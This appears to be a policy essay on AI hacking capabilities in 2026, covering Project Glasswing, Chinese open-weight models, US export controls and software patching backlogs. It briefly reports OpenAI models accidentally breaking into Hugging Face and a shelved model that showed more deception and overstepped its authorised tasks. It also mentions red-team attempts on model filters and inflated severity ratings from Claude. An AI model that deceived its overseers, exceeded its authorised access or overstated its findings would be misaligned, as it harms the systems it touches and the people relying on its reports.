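Evidence on developers outside the United States and China is even scarcer. Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, included a model from the French company Mistral in its 2024 tests, and the model solved fewer than one in ten puzzles without help. That result is too old to show much about Mistral's current models. The British and American institutes' 2026 estimates of the lag use only American and Chinese models, so they contain no scores for Mistral, Sakana AI or Domyn. The missing scores are not evidence that these companies' models are poor at hacking.

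### Foreign states and domestic companies

Much of the case against Chinese developers rests on the assumption that a foreign state with a powerful model is worse than a domestic company with the same model. Americans have a good argument for this. QTFY worked against American targets for eight years, and no American court could order it to stop. Anthropic has no wish to steal from American defence contractors, and it obeys orders. It switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June to comply with the government's restrictions.

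But the comparison is a little unfair, because it compares what a hostile state would do with a model to what a company intends. A company's customers may have other intentions, and its models can attack by accident, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, another American company. The assumption also treats Chinese developers as if they were the Chinese state. The flaw-reporting rule and the contractor market show how the state can gain access to a company's work, but Z.ai and Moonshot publish their best models for everyone, so American agencies such as the NSA can use them too.

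The assumption holds for American networks that Chinese intelligence wants to enter, such as those of defence contractors, power companies and government agencies. It is much less useful to a dentist's office, because few spies want its files.

For a third country, the United States and China are both foreign, as are nearly all the companies. Taiwan and those of China's neighbours whose infrastructure appears in the leaked rehearsal documents have good reason to fear China more, and Iran has equally good reason to fear the United States. A country on good terms with Washington may even be safer because of American models. By June, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped NATO's operators build and deploy AI agents in an exercise in November.

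That protection depends on a government the third country doesn't elect. The June directive in principle covered all foreign nationals, including those from friendly countries, so a hospital in Lyon or Seoul that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access through no fault of its own. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 in the same way. Chen's talk of a public good is self-interested, but it appeals to countries that have noticed this difference. However, attackers targeting them can download the same model.

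Good relations with a model's home country do not protect a country from criminals who use the model. Mexico is a neighbour and major trading partner of the United States, but criminals still broke into its government agencies.

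## Whether restricting American releases lowers the danger

American companies and officials can hold back American models, but they have little say over Chinese ones. Most people who favour holding back a strong model accept that a foreign equivalent will follow within months. They hope defenders can use those months to fix enough software that the foreign model will have less to attack.

### The head-start argument

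This hope depends on four things.

1. The developer keeps the strongest model away from attackers.
2. Defenders get to use it first.
3. They find flaws with it and repair them.
4. Users install the repairs before a comparable model that nobody controls becomes available.

Anthropic acted on the argument on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, through which it gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain widely used software. In a progress report the next month, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it was keeping the model from the public because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model to cause severe harm.

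Anthropic could hold back only its own model, Mythos Preview. It had expected a rival to need 6 to 18 months to release a comparable model, but within weeks Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. GPT-5.5 completed the attack on the simulated network "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI later found that some of the comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic's partners received was much better at writing exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index. On that index, the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a margin of error of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These ranges overlap, so the gap between the two models is uncertain.

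Axios reported that by June OpenAI had a cyber model that beat Mythos 5 on some important benchmarks. OpenAI gave that model only to vetted users. The head start therefore lasted because two competitors limited access, and a third company with equal ability and looser rules could have ended it.

Defenders used the time to find and fix flaws. In about a month, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

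It is unclear whether defenders needed Mythos Preview to find software flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical flaws published by 21 well-known organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched more. A start-up called AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

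A stronger model probably adds most where earlier tools and auditors have left the most to find. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. By contrast, the maintainer of radare2, a program for taking other software apart, had already fixed everything that OpenAI's security programme had found when Anthropic's scanner produced 372 more reports, according to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026).

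### How many flaws defenders repaired

Nobody outside the partner companies knows how many of the 10,000 flaws those companies have repaired. Outsiders can measure repairs only in a separate project, in which Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source programs and reported flaws to the maintainers.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws in these programs, and maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic said such flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can hardly include the 455 flaws still unpatched, so it probably makes patching look faster than it was. Anthropic expected more patches soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

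Anthropic's two public records gave different counts in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the ledger, which lists individual reports. Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives a higher number.

| Measure | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
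| "Patched upstream" on the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen 2026) explains that the dashboard counts every flaw for which a project has published a fix, even if the maintainers never answered Anthropic's report. The dashboard is the better measure of safety, because a fix protects users even if the ledger omits it. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, called the record "a staggering failure", partly because the ledger showed only 15 new fixes in two months. The dashboard shows about 14 times as many.

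By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 possible flaws to maintainers, and 4,458 of them had no known fix. At the autumn's rate of about 26 fixes a week, maintainers would need more than three years to fix them all. If half of those 4,458 turned out not to need a fix, the rest would still take more than a year and a half.

Human review is the bottleneck, because someone has to check each report before anyone can repair the flaw. Anthropic had outside security firms review 6,376 of its findings, and 94.2% were valid. The reviewed findings were only about 17% of the total, as Cornelißen points out, and a finding can count as valid even if it is a duplicate or the maintainers decline to fix it.

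Claude's severity ratings look inflated too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws may therefore be too high, although it comes from a different set of software.

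In October, Anthropic began to pass more of the checking to maintainers. It launched a scanner that projects can ask to use, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that wanted all their reports at once. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. The maintainer of radare2 spotted no false reports in a batch of 372, but maintains more than a million lines of code alone, as a hobby, and has a policy of fixing known flaws within 24 hours.

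Companies with paid staff repaired flaws much faster. Anthropic says that in three weeks, customers of its Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. That is more than three times the number patched through the open-source scan by November, and the model was on general sale. For these companies, being able to change their own code mattered more than having the strongest model.

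A published fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where to look. In August, Anil Madhavapeddy fixed a flaw in the web server library cohttp that let outsiders reach files they shouldn't. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) reports seeing attempts to use the flaw on a live server minutes after proposing the fix in public. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could also find the exploit from a rough description of the problem. Users of open-source software may therefore be in more danger after a fix is published than before, until they install it.

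### Which defenders got the time

A defender's head start lasts from when they get the strong model, or its findings, until anyone can download a comparable model. At the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 on simulated networks, followed in November.

| Defenders | Access from | Time before GLM-5.3's weights | Time before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
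|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | nearly five months | about seven months |
| Partners added later | by June | about three months at most | about five months |
| Projects that joined through the scanner | 8 October | none | about a month |

The first partners had five months, which was long enough to patch flaws and give users time to update. By convention, details of a flaw stay private for about 45 days after a patch appears, so a flaw that took two weeks to patch would need about two months in all.

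Many volunteer maintainers received reports of flaws only after GLM-5.3 was free to download. By Garrity's count, only 9.8% of Anthropic's findings, or about 2,560, had reached a maintainer by early September. The total was 5,087 by November, so about half of those reports arrived after the model's release. The ledger showed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November, which Garrity attributes to other people finding the same flaws while the reports waited. Attackers could probably have found them too.

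The head start worked best for large companies that write their own software and can update it quickly. It did much less for the volunteers whose code those companies also use.

### Two releases that test the argument

Sceptics point out that no cyber catastrophe followed OpenAI's wide release of GPT-5.5. They argue that if GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, Anthropic had no need to hold Mythos back. Epoch AI's finding about the early version weakens this argument. So do OpenAI's restrictions, since the public version had strict safeguards and only vetted defenders could use the permissive one. The release is evidence that the public can safely have a somewhat weaker model with good filters, but not that everyone could safely have an unfiltered Mythos.

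GLM-5.3 is a better test, because anyone could run it without safeguards from the end of August. In early November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had seen no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Two months may be too short for criminals to build a new model into their methods, or for victims to notice attacks. Still, the model's release without effective controls did not lead to immediate disaster.

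VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time, so it doesn't show whether the head start was unnecessary or successful.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 are evidence for wider access. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Glasswing had been running for six months by then, and the flaws were still there. If only one company's partners had been able to search, finding the flaws would have depended on those partners checking the affected code.

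The same episode shows that word of privately reported flaws can leak before fixes are ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media. Defenders stayed days ahead of attackers in this case, but the software's users had unusually strong reasons to hurry.

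### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

The US government first used persuasion. In April 2026 the White House urged Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations, citing national security, Axios reported. Agreeing would have kept the model from more defenders as well as more attackers. But Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 organisations by June.

President Trump rejected a draft executive order on frontier models a few hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. The draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release. The White House feared that this would hurt American companies competing with China, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group, says the rejection reportedly followed objections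 from David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser.

The version that Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and made it voluntary. The NSA designs the secret hacking tests with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order gave them 60 days to do this, according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) adds that the order told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers.

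The order gave officials no power to stop a release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, supports the 30-day review but recommends making it as open as possible to companies and the public. The secret tests do not meet that standard.

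A 30-day review adds a month to the head start if software makers can use the model during that time to search their code for flaws, but it takes a month away if only government testers have access, because foreign developers keep working. With a lag of four to seven months, the lost month would be between a seventh and a quarter of the software makers' head start.

Later in June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, Axios reported. Anthropic may have done so because a company that serves customers over the internet would find it hard to establish every user's nationality. Axios also reported that the administration was debating how to release the models given safety and national security concerns.

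Within weeks of an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the government used another law to take two models off the market. The shutdown was short, and Fable 5 was available again by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried to use it to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models.

The order probably did little to stop criminals. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 had filters that FAR.AI could not get past in July. The order may have interrupted foreign companies that were copying the models' answers, but a few weeks' interruption would not have set them back much. Defenders, including some of the NSA's own analysts, lost their best tools at once.

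OpenAI's restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the company imposed it on itself. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled a release planned for October. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

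Those faults matter for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its product by about a month. But a company that shelves a product can still run the model internally, where Toner thinks the danger begins.

### The objection that limits help Chinese developers

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios during the June shutdown that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously right now at the Americans fighting between themselves". If China already has strong private models, as Stamos thinks possible, restricting American ones takes tools from defenders without giving them a head start over the Chinese state.

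Defenders also use the newest models to anticipate future threats. An open-source security researcher, whom Axios did not name, studied frontier models to see how their ability to find flaws and manipulate people was changing. The researcher worried that restricting access to American models would leave defenders with fewer ways to prepare for Chinese ones.

The commercial part of the objection had some support that same month. With Fable 5 switched off, Axios described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the best available model for web development, based on a public ranking. One benchmarking company rated it equal to GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. Tokyo's Sakana AI advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Customers who leave because of a sudden shutdown may not return when it ends.

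The best reply is that a narrow restriction doesn't have these effects. While Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, it kept selling Opus 4.7, which its customers used to patch thousands of flaws. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with filters and gave vetted defenders a freer version. Neither policy left ordinary customers without an American model. The objection is much stronger against the Commerce Department's order than against Glasswing.

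Holding a model back also gives its developer time to build safeguards. In May, Anthropic said it did not yet have good enough safeguards to release a model like Mythos. By June it had released Fable 5, which offered much the same ability with filters. The restriction delayed general use by about two months, and the version customers got resisted attack better than most rivals.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that one of the most effective responses is to give defenders access to advanced hacking abilities first. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies support. Meserole also argues that the new models were in line with long-term trends and should have surprised nobody. The evidence for this comes mainly from programming and finding flaws, where progress had been steady. Epoch AI saw a jump because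 its index mostly measures exploits. If Meserole is right about finding flaws, governments could have prepared maintainers for the flood of reports before Mythos Preview existed, and gained time without restricting releases.

Holding back American models may also encourage foreign developers to be cautious. After Anthropic held back Mythos, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and Moonshot said it aimed not to extend the frontier. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's decision influenced them, and pressure from Beijing or foreign customers could explain their caution equally well. A two-week delay also does little to help a software maintainer with hundreds of bug reports to check.

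The months gained by restricting releases in 2026 were valuable, mostly to companies that could use the time. Further delays will likely be less valuable if Anthropic and OpenAI find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them. Paying people to check and fix flaws would then improve safety more than restricting releases for another month. CSIS asks Congress to fund this kind of work for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

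### Why a ban on Chinese models would not stop attackers

American lawmakers have discussed limiting American organisations' use of Chinese models, or examining it more closely, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*. Such a law could keep a hidden backdoor out of a bank's software, stop employees from sending confidential data to servers in China, and reduce Chinese developers' income from American customers.

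An American ban on foreign models would hardly affect attacks on American networks. Suppose a criminal in another country downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, rents computers outside the United States and attacks a hospital in Ohio. The ban would apply to the hospital, which never used the model, but not to the criminal, the rented computers or the website that supplied the weights. A criminal inside the United States would already be breaking laws with much heavier penalties than the ban is likely to carry.

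Congress could require American websites to remove the weights and American cloud companies to check who rents powerful chips. The checks might do some good, since the strongest open-weight models are too large to run on ordinary computers. But copies of the weights would remain available elsewhere, and attackers could rent chips abroad.

A ban on Chinese models would hurt defenders who obey the law, as it would have hurt Hugging Face in July. It would also deprive small software projects of a cheap way to search for flaws in their own code, while attackers would still search that code with the same models. Lawmakers who want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems, such as power stations, could avoid most of this harm with a rule that covers only those systems.

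Export controls on chips and action against covert copying have a better chance of lowering the danger, because they work before a Chinese developer publishes a model. Meserole went too far in telling Congress that any effort to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective without action against copying. GLM-5.3 seems to have learned to write exploits largely from its own practice, and fixing software protects its users no matter how the attacker's model learned.

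### What an agreement with China could cover

An international agreement could govern when Chinese companies publish their model weights, which American law cannot do. Beijing has proposed export controls on malware tools, which suggests that it has some interest in limits.

The easiest promise to check would be a minimum delay between launching a strong model on its developer's own service and publishing its weights. Anyone can see when weights appear, so neither government would need to inspect the other's laboratories. Z.ai waited about two weeks with GLM-5.3, and Moonshot waited less than five weeks with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two weeks to patch a flaw and 45 days for users to install the patch come to 59 days, so a two-month delay would fit the timetable that defenders already use. The delay would help only if software makers could use the model during that time to search their code for flaws.

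China would probably ask for something in return. Zhou Hongyi has complained that China was excluded from Glasswing, so Washington could offer Chinese software makers the findings about their own products. But under China's reporting rule, the state security ministry could see those findings before users had a fix. Many Chinese products contain the same open-source code as American ones, so sharing the findings could help the hackers the agreement was meant to hinder.

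A delay in releases would leave state hackers free to use unpublished models, since neither the American nor the Chinese government would let the other check what its intelligence agencies have. It would mainly reduce the danger from criminals and smaller states. The two countries' interests are closest there, because Chinese hospitals and banks run vulnerable software too.

### The British forecast for 2027

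The NCSC doubts that today's strongest abilities will stay restricted for long. Martin quotes its judgement that open-weight models will likely have the present capability of the best closed models in 2027. AISI cited that judgement in December, when it published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The forecast is consistent with the recent lag of four to seven months, and some earlier forecasts overestimated the lag. CSIS reported in 2026 that most assessments expected China to match the new American models in slightly less than a year, if it had not already. Z.ai came close to matching Mythos Preview at writing exploits about four months after that model appeared.

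If the NCSC is right, criminals will be able to download a model with hacking skill like GPT-6.2 Astra's in 2027, with no filters and no one monitoring its use. American restrictions could change the date by a few months at most. Horne's warning was mainly about weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", which they can start fixing now. Anthropic's advice to them is mostly old: install updates sooner, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep records detailed enough to reveal a break-in.
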